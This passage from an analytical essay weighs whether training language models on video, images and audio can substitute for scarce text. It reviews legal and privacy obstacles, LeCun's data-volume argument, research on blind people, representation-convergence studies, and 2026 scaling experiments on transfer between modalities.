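The law on training with online video is unsettled. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on training language models with books. One also held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies, and the other said the authors suing Meta had failed to present enough evidence of market harm. Neither case decided the question for video. The ruling on pirated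 copies may matter more for video than for text, because a developer without a licence often has to get around a platform's download controls. In the European Union, copyright law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible works, but rights holders can opt out of commercial uses.

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total supply of text data by much, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a company had used their work and large publishers could sell licences. Video may be harder to obtain, since a filmmaker, a musician and a broadcaster can each hold rights to the same clip, and a few platforms control access to most video.

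Privacy is a separate obstacle, even where copyright allows training. Steel and colleagues estimate that 18% of TikTok videos show children (confidence interval 13% to 25%). Private recordings are more sensitive, and there may be more of them than public ones. Epoch AI estimates that WhatsApp voice notes alone could amount to 1 to 10 trillion seconds over ten years, at least as much as all the public audio in its count. Training on them would raise the same legal problems as training on private messages, and recordings of people's voices and homes reveal more than text does. A company that pays people to record their work can get their consent and a licence before filming starts, but customers and colleagues may still appear in the footage without having agreed to it.

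## What could a model learn by observation that text does not contain?

The usual reason to train on video while unused text remains is that watching the world teaches things nobody has written down. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this view. After 12 years at Meta, he founded AMI, which builds world models. A world model in his sense predicts what happens next from the current state of the world and an imagined action, so a system can compare actions before taking one. He argued in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026) that such models need to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data.

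### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun's most quoted argument compares how much data a child and a language model take in. In the 2024 version, given in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a language model trains on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. By these figures, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, roughly fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

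The multiplication is right, but LeCun has since changed the figures. By 2026 he assumed that 2 million nerve fibres each carry one byte a second, a tenth of his earlier rate. He also estimated the training text at 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 9 × 10^13 bytes. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he says the child and the model have each taken in about 10^14 bytes.

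The result depends on how many bytes are counted for each second of vision. The table shows LeCun's rate alongside two others taken from the estimates of online video.

| Visual data per second | Basis for the rate | Total over 16,000 hours | Compared with 9 × 10^13 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes | LeCun, 2024 | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 13 times as much |
| 2 megabytes | LeCun, 2026 | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | 1.3 times as much |
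| 0.2 megabytes | Compressed high-definition video | 1.2 × 10^13 bytes | about an eighth |
| 44 bytes | Epoch AI's compact image tokenizer | 2.5 × 10^9 bytes | about 1/36,000 |

Text compresses too. A loss of about 1.9 nats per token, roughly what the Chinchilla formula gives, is 2.7 bits, so a good model could store a three-byte token in about a ninth of the space. That would reduce the text to about 10^13 bytes, close to the figure for compressed video. So the calculation doesn't show that a child has received more information than a language model.

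It is also weaker evidence about video than it seems. YouTube receives 500 hours of uploads a minute, which adds up to 16,000 hours in about half an hour. If that much visual data were enough for common sense, developers could have built models with common sense years ago. Children evidently learn a great deal from little data, but this may depend as much on how they learn, or on what evolution built in, as on what they see.

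LeCun argues that training a model to predict every pixel of the next frame fails, because nobody can predict the texture of a carpet that the camera hasn't reached yet. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of the scene and ignores the rest. The byte count therefore counts in full the detail that his own method is designed to discard. So his argument, as he means it, is for a different kind of training, and gives little support to simply adding video tokens to a language model.

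### What words leave out

A better version of the argument is that text leaves out information about the world. Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, call text "a lossy compression of reality" that misses much of the world's physics, geometry and causality. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* (Alexi Gladstone, 2026) describes a photograph of a boat on a mountain lake in more than 90 words, but the description still lacks the pattern of the ripples and the shape of the rocks.

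What text leaves out matters only if it is useful, and skills are the most convincing example. LeCun points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher in one go. Neither learns the skill from a book. When people are asked how a water bottle would look after a quarter turn, they picture it instead of reasoning in words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can't fully put into words, and a model can't learn the unwritten part from text.

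But people learn to drive by practising, not by watching. As they practise, they feel the pedals and the pull of the car in a bend, which video doesn't record. The argument from skills is therefore stronger for recordings that include actions and forces than for ordinary online video.

### Text as the distilled result of observation

In the same interview, Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun replied that language is too approximate and carries too little information to build a model of the world from. Both can be right, for different subjects. In Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell notes that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. He was expressing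 doubt about deep learning, which he had not seen do anything similar. His point is also a good argument for training on text, since a model can read the equations in a textbook but would have to rediscover them from video.

Researchers also disagree about whether words need grounding, meaning a connection through the senses to the things they refer to. *Language writ large* suggests that regularities in language at very large scale may explain why ungrounded models make as much sense as they do. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* leaves the question open and proposes comparing the concepts of text-only and grounded systems. As one would expect, language models may struggle to judge how strongly a word relates to particular senses or actions, according to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*. But fine-tuning on some human ratings improves their judgements substantially, so part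 of the problem may be how models use what they have already learned.

### The evidence from blindness

Studying people blind from birth can test whether reasoning depends on sight. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review, reports that their concepts strongly resemble those of sighted people, even for objects and events that people usually learn about by seeing them. *Adults’ spatial scaling of tactile maps* reports that they also typically match sighted people on spatial tasks, relying on words and movement more than mental pictures. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) found no difference in how blind and sighted adults reasoned about other people's minds, although blind adults had less information to go on in conversation.

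The differences between blind and sighted people's knowledge are in details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which both groups knew that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found the largest differences for animals, while blind participants gestured as often as sighted ones for objects that people handle. This fits the idea that language contains what people find worth saying, since few people have a reason to write that a bear is bigger than a cow.

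Brodsky quotes LeCun's answer that blind children learn through touch instead. This is a fair answer on grounding, because blind people also hear, move and handle things, unlike a text-only model. But it weakens the argument from byte counts. Touch carries much less data than sight, so if children can learn the same things through touch, the volume of visual data can't be what matters.

### What text-only training teaches about images

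Language models pick up a surprising amount of visual knowledge from text, including how to write code that draws objects and whole scenes. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran over 100 controlled experiments to find out where this knowledge comes from. They trained language models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone, then connected each to a ready-made vision encoder. They trained the combined models briefly on a million captioned images and about two million image-based instructions, then gave them 16 visual tests. Comparing the scores could show which kinds of text best prepared a model for images.

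A little text describing the visible world improved visual performance, but the benefit soon levelled off. Text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving performance until it made up about 75% of the mixture. The best mixture in a search over many blends had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. Its average score was 32.7%, against 30.7% for the worst, so the choice of text made a modest difference.

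Perception, such as reading a chart or noticing a small object, depended more on the vision encoder and on the later training with images. When Han and colleagues removed the instructions that taught perception, scores on perception tasks fell most. By contrast, more reasoning text helped on reasoning-heavy visual tasks with all three encoders they tried.

These results suggest that models can get much of their reasoning ability from text and their ability to see from images. They count against the claim that a model must observe the world before it can reason about pictures. They don't show what video could add to reasoning, because none of the language models trained on video. Some visual tests are also easier than they look. Han and colleagues found that models can learn to use language cues to answer questions about pictures they can't see.

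### Whether models of text and images converge

If text and images record the same world, models trained on either might come to represent it in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models' representations do become more alike as the models grow, whatever data they train on. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

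To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The score is the average share that matched, so 1 means complete agreement, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot missing.

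Huh and colleagues also explain why models trained on pictures and models trained on words might converge. Their argument assumes a world of separate events that a camera or a writer can each record without losing anything. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. An optimal model gives observations a and b a similarity of log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. The log term is called pointwise mutual information, and it is high when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. Since recording loses nothing, the probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so both models arrive at the same similarities. In a small test with real data, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how they occur together in images. The layout was roughly the same as one made from text, and both resembled human perception.

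Huh and colleagues say the hypothesis implies that the best language model should also train on images, and that some number of pixels would be as useful for training as a word. But people who favour text have used the same hypothesis to argue that other data is unnecessary, since models trained on different kinds of data would arrive at the same representation. The proof also assumes that text loses nothing important, which is the main point in dispute. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect representations to agree only to the extent that the two kinds of data share information.

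Later tests suggest that vision and language models share mostly broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 million images to choose from instead of 1,024. Agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. With so many candidates, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption to one naming the same make. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. The link between language models' ability and their agreement with vision models also weakened, as recent language models did not continue the earlier trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

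The result also depends on how agreement is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the scores for the agreement expected between unrelated models. After this correction, the overlap between nearest neighbours still grew with model size, but most of the growth in agreement about overall structure disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the hypothesis claims the strongest form of agreement, while the evidence supports one of the weakest.

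*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), by researchers in Munich and Paris, shows that the original trend still holds for newer models when the captions are detailed and clean. Agreement reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind of data. It correlated with scores on general knowledge and school science, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The researchers again used 1,024 pairs per test, so Koepke and colleagues' objection still applies. The mathematics result matters for scaling because it suggests that images and text share knowledge about the world, not skill at step-by-step reasoning.

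Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation. Each model must train on pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph. Next-word prediction instead pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, so the model also learns the writer's style and word choice. Balestriero and LeCun's text model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 on the hypothesis's original test of agreement with vision models, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154. This is strong evidence that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to reach that agreement. We can infer little from it about what text lacks, because the proof assumes that each observation fully determines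 the scene, which captions don't do.

None of these studies added images to a language model's training to test whether its language improved. Similar representations make such a benefit more plausible, but a language model can match a vision model on which things resemble a dog and still gain nothing from training on pictures of dogs.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The dispute becomes easier to judge once the information in two kinds of data is split up. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, do this with a method called partial information decomposition. For data X₁ and X₂ and a target Y that a model has to predict, the total information about Y is:

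I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either kind of data supplies on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second kind, and S is synergistic information, which only the two kinds together supply.

In their digit task, for example, a model gets a picture of four digits and a recording of four spoken digits, and must produce a four-digit answer. If the picture shows 7, 1, 3, 8 and the spoken digits are 5, 2, 3, 6, the correct answer is 7234.

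| Digit of the answer | How the task sets it | Kind of information | A comparable case with video and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | First digit in the picture | Unique to images | How a potter's hands move |
| 2 | Second digit in the recording | Unique to audio | The wording of a law, found only in text |
| 3 | Third digit, the same in both | Redundant | Dropped glasses break |
| 4 | Last digit of 8 + 6 | Synergistic | Which bolt a mechanic means by "this one" |

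Knowing only the 8 reveals nothing about the last digit of the answer, since the spoken digit could be anything.

Ma and Narayanan held the amount of each kind of data fixed and varied how much of it came in pairs. They also used two sets of questions about photographs, one in which a model can often answer from the question text alone and another (NLVR2) in which it needs both the text and the pictures. Extra unpaired data reduced the loss on redundant and unique information but never on synergistic information. Unpaired data also helped more once the model had seen some pairs. Adding 124,000 unpaired questions cut the loss on the first set by 0.92 with 128 pairs and by 1.20 with 4,000 pairs.

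The synergistic loss fell only after the model had seen enough pairs, whereas scaling laws would predict a gradual decline. In the digit task, it stayed at chance until the model had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. On NLVR2, the threshold varied between runs, with a median of about 2,550 pairs. The order of the training data also mattered. When all the pairs came first, the model learned to add the digits and then forgot how.

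From this, Ma and Narayanan build a scaling law with a separate data penalty for each of the four parts. Using runs with less than half their data paired, the best version predicted the loss of fully paired training with an error of 3.2%, compared with 10.4% for the best extension of an earlier law. They chose it from 16 versions, which makes its result look somewhat better than it is, but most of the 16 beat the earlier laws.

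The experiments are small and differ from pretraining. The models had between about half a million and 210 million parameters and learned from labelled examples, at most 256,000 of each kind. Pretraining uses no labels, and Ma and Narayanan leave it to future work. The digit task is also constructed so that unpaired data can't teach the sum. The threshold of a few thousand pairs therefore can't be used to estimate how much paired video a large model would need.

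The four-part split is still useful because it shows that people who argue about video often have different targets in mind. Video adds little if the target is a legal question, but if the target is the movement of a robot's hand, much of what matters may be unique to video or touch. Video can replace missing text only where the two are redundant, and in those cases a developer could often use the text instead. The single transfer coefficient in Khandelwal and colleagues' law combines all of these cases.

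### How often text comes with matching video

If synergy requires paired data, the supply of pairs matters as much as the total amount of video. Gladstone argues that text is seldom naturally aligned with other modalities. People have to add captions to pictures, and a caption such as "a dog playing in a park" leaves out the breed, the pose and the light. Video and sound are naturally aligned, because a slamming door makes its noise as it shuts. He therefore attributes the lack of transfer between text and images to the poor match between them, rather than to model design or scale.

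Wu and colleagues found some gain in spatial reasoning, so Gladstone overstates the lack of transfer when he says that nobody has observed any. He may also underrate speech. Software can transcribe the talk in a video and timestamp every word, which gives a developer text alongside pictures at very low cost. A cook who explains each step produces good paired data this way. But much of the talk in videos has nothing to do with what is on screen, so someone chatting to the camera, for example, produces very little.

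### What each view predicts

LeCun's view implies that language models will keep failing at physical tasks however large they grow, and that systems predicting abstract states from video will overtake them. In the World Economic Forum's *debating technology* in January 2025, he said he expected a new kind of AI architecture within three to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. He also said that language models can't reason or do complex planning. Progress since then has made that claim hard to defend, so physical tasks are now the main test of his view.

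People who see text as distilled knowledge should expect training on video to improve a model's visual and physical skills but barely raise its scores on text-based tests. They should also expect training on more text to improve language skills more than using the same compute on video, as long as good text remains. A clear gain in mathematics or coding from training on silent video would be strong evidence against their view.

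If Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is right, adding images to a fixed amount of text should improve a model's language ability even without captions, and it should be possible to measure how many images give the same improvement as a given amount of extra text. If Koepke and colleagues are right that images and text share only coarse structure, any such gain should be limited to general knowledge and level off early.

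If Ma and Narayanan's results apply to pretraining, unpaired video won't help with tasks that need words and pictures together, and paired video may show no benefit on those tasks until it passes a threshold. A small experiment that finds no gain would then be weak evidence against paired video. But supporters of video could explain away any failure by saying the threshold is higher, so the idea is testable only if they say in advance roughly where the threshold should be.

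Gladstone predicts that within five to ten years the most powerful multimodal systems will learn mainly from video and audio, and text will mostly be a convenient way for people to use them. This prediction will be wrong if the best systems of the mid-2030s still get most of their ability from text.

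## Does training on images, video or audio improve language and reasoning?

In controlled experiments, adding images or video to a fixed amount of text has slightly improved, slightly worsened or barely changed how well models predict text. The clearest reported gain on text-only questions is in spatial reasoning.

### An early prediction that scale would end competition

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained over 250 models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules written as strings of symbols. Each mixed run used two kinds of data, with half the tokens from each.

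They say that two modalities compete when a joint model predicts them worse, on average, than two separate models that each saw the same amount of one modality. When the joint model does better, they call it synergy. Their formula for the joint model's loss is:

L(i, j) = ½ [L(i) + L(j)] − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

L(i) and L(j) are the losses of the separate models, and C is the largest possible gain from the information the two modalities share. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the modalities, which shrinks as the model size N and the total data D grow. If C is positive, a large enough model with enough data must therefore reach synergy. The formula cannot describe competition that persists at scale.

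Aghajanyan and colleagues used fits to smaller models to predict that one model trained on both speech and text would start to outperform separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on slightly more data than that, and it did outperform the separate models. This is good evidence for their formula because they made the prediction in advance. But they tested only one pair of modalities at this size, and their measure averages speech and text, so the gain may have come mostly from speech.

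They also found that learning could stall in one modality while the average loss kept falling. A model with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving on speech for about 15,000 training steps. Larger models stalled less, which suggests that the modalities were competing partly for limited capacity.

### Silent video and captioned images

In March 2026 Tong and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that included video without any words. Their models used 1.5 billion parameters for each token and trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. All except a text-only model also trained on 520 billion multimodal tokens. At 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, that is about 560,000 hours of video.

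The comparison used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. On held-out web text, the model trained on text and silent video did slightly better than the text-only model. On a separate collection of notes, which resembled the training text less, it did slightly worse. The model trained on text and captioned images had the worst perplexity on both tests.

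Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused the harm, because they are written so differently from ordinary web text. To check, they turned samples of text into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared the averages. Ordinary web captions were closest to the training text, at a distance of 0.196, followed by captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock at 0.215 and captions rewritten by an AI model at 0.286. Perplexity was worse with the two more distant sources, especially on the notes. Three sources of captions are too few to establish the cause, but the explanation fits the finding that silent video did no harm.

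The video roughly doubled the training compute, so it isn't enough that it did no harm. Another 520 billion tokens of fresh text would have lowered the loss by 0.02 to 0.04 under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, depending on which version of the constants is used. That would have reduced perplexity by 2% to 4%.

The clear benefits were in the added modality, in answering questions about images. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual question answering, and others on 20 billion tokens of it plus 80 billion tokens of silent video, captioned images or plain text. All of the mixed models answered questions about images better than the first model, including the one whose additional data was plain text.

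The same paper also compares multimodal and text-only models trained with 10^21 FLOP. Among dense models, the multimodal one did better on web text, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6. Among mixture-of-experts models, the text-only one did better, with 12.0 against 12.3. The paper doesn't make clear whether the compute budget includes the image tokens. If it does, the dense result is impressive, because the multimodal model would have seen much less text. But since which model did better depended on the architecture, the comparison is weak support for either side.

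### How much compute it takes to match a text-only model

In July 2026 Wu and colleagues estimated more directly how much adding images to the training data hurts performance. They trained models that use 71 million to 3 billion parameters per token, with 0, 10, 20 or 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens. The multimodal data consisted of captioned images and web documents with pictures among the paragraphs. The models took images as input but did not generate them, and the training loss covered only text.

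For each mixture, the researchers fitted a curve of text loss against text compute, which excludes the compute spent on multimodal tokens. At the highest share of multimodal data, reaching a given text loss took 89.9% of the text compute needed without images. But processing the multimodal tokens raised total compute to 1.3 times the text compute, so the total was 1.3 × 0.899, or 1.169 times the text-only budget.

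| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Text compute needed | Total compute needed | Value of multimodal compute, relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.2% | 104.7% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 91.5% | 109.8% | 0.46 |
| 30 | 89.9% | 116.9% | 0.37 |

The last column is a further calculation from the paper's results, dividing the text compute saved by the multimodal compute used. In the first row, multimodal tokens use compute equal to 9.5% of the text-only budget and save 4.8% of that budget in text compute, which gives 0.50. By this measure, a multimodal token is worth roughly 0.4 to 0.5 of a text token. This applies to compute-optimal training, in which the best model size also changes, so the ratio could differ for a model of fixed size.

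The return also falls quickly. Going from 20 to 30 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens uses another 8.7% of the text-only budget and saves only another 1.6%, a value of about 0.18. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the fit, but it gives no reason to expect much larger shares of images to keep replacing text at the initial rate.

Part of the benefit may come from extra training steps. Each step covered about 8 million tokens of any kind, so a model trained on images as well as text took more steps to get through the same text. The extra updates can lower the loss even if the model learns nothing about language from the images. Wu and colleagues had no control for this, such as a run with blank images.

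### What happened to reasoning scores

The table gives average scores on the 16 text benchmarks for the largest of these models, which uses 3 billion parameters per token.

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | After 250 billion text tokens | After 250 billion tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| 10 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| 20 | 45.2 | 44.1 |
| 30 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

Every multimodal model scored higher than the text-only one when both had trained on the same amount of text, but lower when both had trained on the same total number of tokens, and therefore with the same compute. The differences are small, and the average score can change by a point from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next.

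Individual benchmarks don't show a general gain in reasoning either. After training on the same amount of text, the three multimodal models scored 2 to 5 points higher than the text-only model on the GSM8K word problems. On MATH, a harder math test, all three scored slightly lower. They did better on one coding test and about the same on another. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the text-only model's score rose by five points between its last two checkpoints, so differences of a few points on one test mean little.

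### Spatial reasoning without pictures

The best evidence of transfer to language comes from SpatialEval, which includes questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on the largest share of images answered more of these questions correctly than text-only models did. The gap was very small for the two smallest models and widened with model size, which would make sense if a model needs enough capacity to apply what it learns from pictures to text.

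The full results are less consistent than this comparison suggests. The table below shows SpatialEval scores averaged over the last three checkpoints of the largest model, which reduces noise.

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Average SpatialEval score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1 |
| 10 | 39.2 |
| 20 | 36.3 |
| 30 | 42.2 |

The model trained with 20 multimodal tokens per 100 scored lower on spatial reasoning than the one trained with none, which suggests that images don't steadily improve it. The gain at the highest share of multimodal tokens is large enough to take seriously, and repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether it is real.

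Even if it is, the images may not be the whole cause. Captions and illustrated documents often say where things are, with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind", and a model could learn spatial language from those words. Training a model on the same text without the pictures would show how much the images contribute, but Wu and colleagues did not do this.

### When images cancel text

In October 2026 Khandelwal and colleagues reported the opposite effect on text. They ran 268 experiments with models of 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens. They mixed text, images and audio in many proportions, and the models learned to generate all three.

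Khandelwal and colleagues' scaling law multiplies the amount of text by a transfer factor, e^(vh), where h is the image share of the training mixture. For images, they found v = −0.558. Suppose a developer trains on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens. Images then make up one-eleventh of the mixture, and the effective amount of text falls by about 5%, or 51 billion tokens by their calculation. Each image token therefore reduces the effective amount of text by about half a token.

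Sharing the model's capacity also hurts text performance. With this mixture, the formula treats the model as if it had about 4% fewer parameters for text, a penalty that matters less as models grow.

Audio had no measurable effect on text. The fitted coefficient was slightly positive, at 0.146, but when the researchers refitted the law leaving out one model size at a time, it averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.37. The true effect could therefore be a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Images harmed audio more than they harmed text, with a coefficient of −0.795.

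Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three further runs, and eight of its nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured loss. These runs are a weaker test of how images affect text. The largest trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but images made up less than 4% of them, so even a badly wrong coefficient would barely have changed the predicted text loss. In another run, a finished text model continued training on a mixture that was only one-fifth text. Its text loss rose sharply, and the prediction for that loss was the only one off by more than 2.6%.

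### Captions compared with illustrated documents

In a November 2026 study of models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, Liew and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They separate two effects of multimodal data on text loss. Multimodal tokens teach the model something about text, but they also pull it away from the kind of text it is tested on.

In their fits, training on one token from an illustrated web document improves performance on text as much as training on 0.77 of a text token. For a token from captioned images, the figure is 0.44. The penalty for moving away from ordinary text depends on the share of multimodal data, and it is much larger for captioned images than for illustrated documents.

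Their formula can show which effect is larger. One example is a comparison between their 300-million-parameter model, trained on 56 billion tokens of which 45% are multimodal, and a model trained only on the text in that data.

| Multimodal data | Fall in text loss from learning | Rise in text loss from the shift | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned images | 0.024 | 0.056 | +0.032 (worse) |
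| Illustrated documents | 0.036 | 0.022 | −0.014 (better) |

These figures come from putting the published constants into the formula. For captions, the formula gives a total text loss of 3.42, close to the 3.41 that Liew and colleagues measured in a real run. So the same model can become better or worse at predicting text, depending on the kind of text paired with the images.

### Why the studies disagree

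Wu and colleagues estimate the value of a visual token at about +0.5, while Khandelwal and colleagues estimate it at about −0.5. These estimates aren't strictly comparable, since one measures compute along a compute-optimal curve and the other measures tokens at a fixed model size. But both studies compare models at a given amount of text or text compute, so this difference is unlikely to explain the opposite signs.

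Comparing the designs suggests a better explanation. The last column shows the effect on text prediction when the text stays the same.

| Study | Added data | Does the model generate the added modality? | Effect on text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Silent video | Yes | Almost none |
| Tong and colleagues | Captioned images | Yes | Worse |
| Wu and colleagues | Captioned images and illustrated documents | No | Better |
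| Khandelwal and colleagues | Captioned images | Yes | Worse |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Speech, some of it mixed with text | Yes | Almost none |
| Liew and colleagues | Captioned images | No | Worse |
| Liew and colleagues | Illustrated documents | No | Better |

Differences in the text that accompanies the images could explain all of these results. Captions alone make text prediction worse, data that includes illustrated documents makes it better, and video without words leaves it about the same. This explanation is an inference from separate studies that differ in many other ways, and none of them tested it directly. One result also counts against it, because Tong and colleagues found that adding captioned Shutterstock images slightly improved prediction of web text in smaller runs with up to 100 billion tokens each of text and captioned images.

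If the inference is right, much of the benefit Wu and colleagues found may come from extra text. If half of the multimodal tokens were words as useful as ordinary text, a multimodal token would be worth half a text token on average, even if the images taught the model nothing about language. The share of words may be much lower, since a single image can take up as many as 1,536 tokens. But until someone trains on the same documents without their images, the value of 0.4 to 0.5 is an upper estimate of what the images contribute.

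Generating images is another possible cause, because it takes up capacity that a model could otherwise use for language. Khandelwal and colleagues found some support for this when they looked at the effect of text on vision. Text helped their models understand images (a coefficient of +0.400) but interfered with generating them (−0.716). When Tong and colleagues balanced the image and text losses automatically during training, their main model produced better images, but its text perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36.

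However, generation can't be the whole explanation. Tong and colleagues' models learned to generate video frames with almost no loss in text performance, while captions harmed Liew and colleagues' models, which read images but didn't generate them.

The evidence on tokenizers is similar. Khandelwal and colleagues convert images into symbols from a fixed vocabulary, whereas the other three groups represent them as lists of numbers. A fixed vocabulary might interfere more with text, but Khandelwal and colleagues also used one for audio, which had no clear effect on text. Tong and colleagues compared several ways of representing images as numbers, and all gave text perplexity close to that of a text-only model. Raw pixels did best, so avoiding harm to text doesn't depend on a ready-made vision encoder. None of these studies compared a fixed vocabulary with lists of numbers while keeping everything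 else the same.

Wu et al. and Khandelwal et al. both used images paired with text, so pairing doesn't explain why they found opposite effects. Pairing may still matter for other abilities. Ma and Narayanan's work suggests that tasks that combine words and pictures require paired data, but the text-only tests here don't include such tasks.

The design of the network probably accounts for some of the difference. In Tong and colleagues' model, giving text and images separate layers in some parts, instead of shared ones, lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. Wu and colleagues used 128 experts and activated 8 for each token, while Khandelwal and colleagues activated 2 of 16. Using more, smaller experts may make it easier to keep images from interfering with text, but less interference doesn't explain why images would help.

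### Text often helps vision more

Evidence that language helps vision is stronger, though not uniform. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models that started from a trained language model with ones that started from scratch. The models that started from scratch needed over ten times as much data to reach a similar loss on image captions. Captions are text, so a trained language model has a head start. But Tong and colleagues also found that adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved image generation, which is a harder test.

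Khandelwal and colleagues found the opposite for image generation, and Liew and colleagues found that a text token was worth only 0.013 of a caption-data token for reducing caption loss. The effect seems to depend on the type of task. Learning what words mean helps a model follow a request for a picture or answer a question about one, but it may not help much with predicting the exact wording of a web caption.

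This asymmetry favors the direction of transfer that is less useful to a developer running short of text. A good language model is a good starting point for learning from images, but a developer who wants better mathematics or coding needs transfer from images back to language.

### What larger models might change

The largest model in the four 2026 studies used 3.8 billion parameters per token, and the most text any model was trained on was 520 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 70 times as much. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a larger model in 2023, but on only about 50 billion tokens.

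In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, an amount meant to be closer to what a child hears. In 2024 the organisers added a track in which half of the words came with images, and they reported that no entry in that track beat their baseline models. Images therefore proved hard to exploit even when text was very scarce, although the competition wasn't designed to measure what they added.

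Extrapolating to larger scales gives conflicting answers. The formula of Aghajanyan and colleagues predicts that competition fades as models and datasets grow, and the widening gap in maze and map questions is consistent with that. But Liew and colleagues found that the text penalty stayed nearly constant as they increased model size. In their formula, the benefit of extra tokens shrinks with longer training while the penalty remains. With ten times as many tokens as in the earlier example, illustrated documents would lower text loss by about 0.008 through learning but raise it by 0.023 through the shift, making it worse overall. This calculation goes far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, so it mainly illustrates the risk of extrapolating and is not a reliable forecast.

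The estimate by Wu and colleagues is limited in a different way, because they assumed that all the mixtures approach the same minimum text loss and improve at the same rate. This assumption makes their percentages the same at every scale. It also means the fit can't show whether images would lower the minimum, which matters most once no more text is available.

None of these studies tested a model that had run out of text. Tong and colleagues' silent-video experiment came closest, holding text fixed and adding a large amount of video. But its model used 1.5 billion parameters per token and trained on 520 billion text tokens, about 17 times the compute-optimal amount. A lack of text limited that model much less than it would limit a very large model that had already trained on all the good text available. A larger model would also have more capacity to learn from video and more to gain from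 any information that text lacks. The near-zero effect in small models is a reason to doubt large gains in language, but it doesn't rule them out.

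## What do models learn from video?

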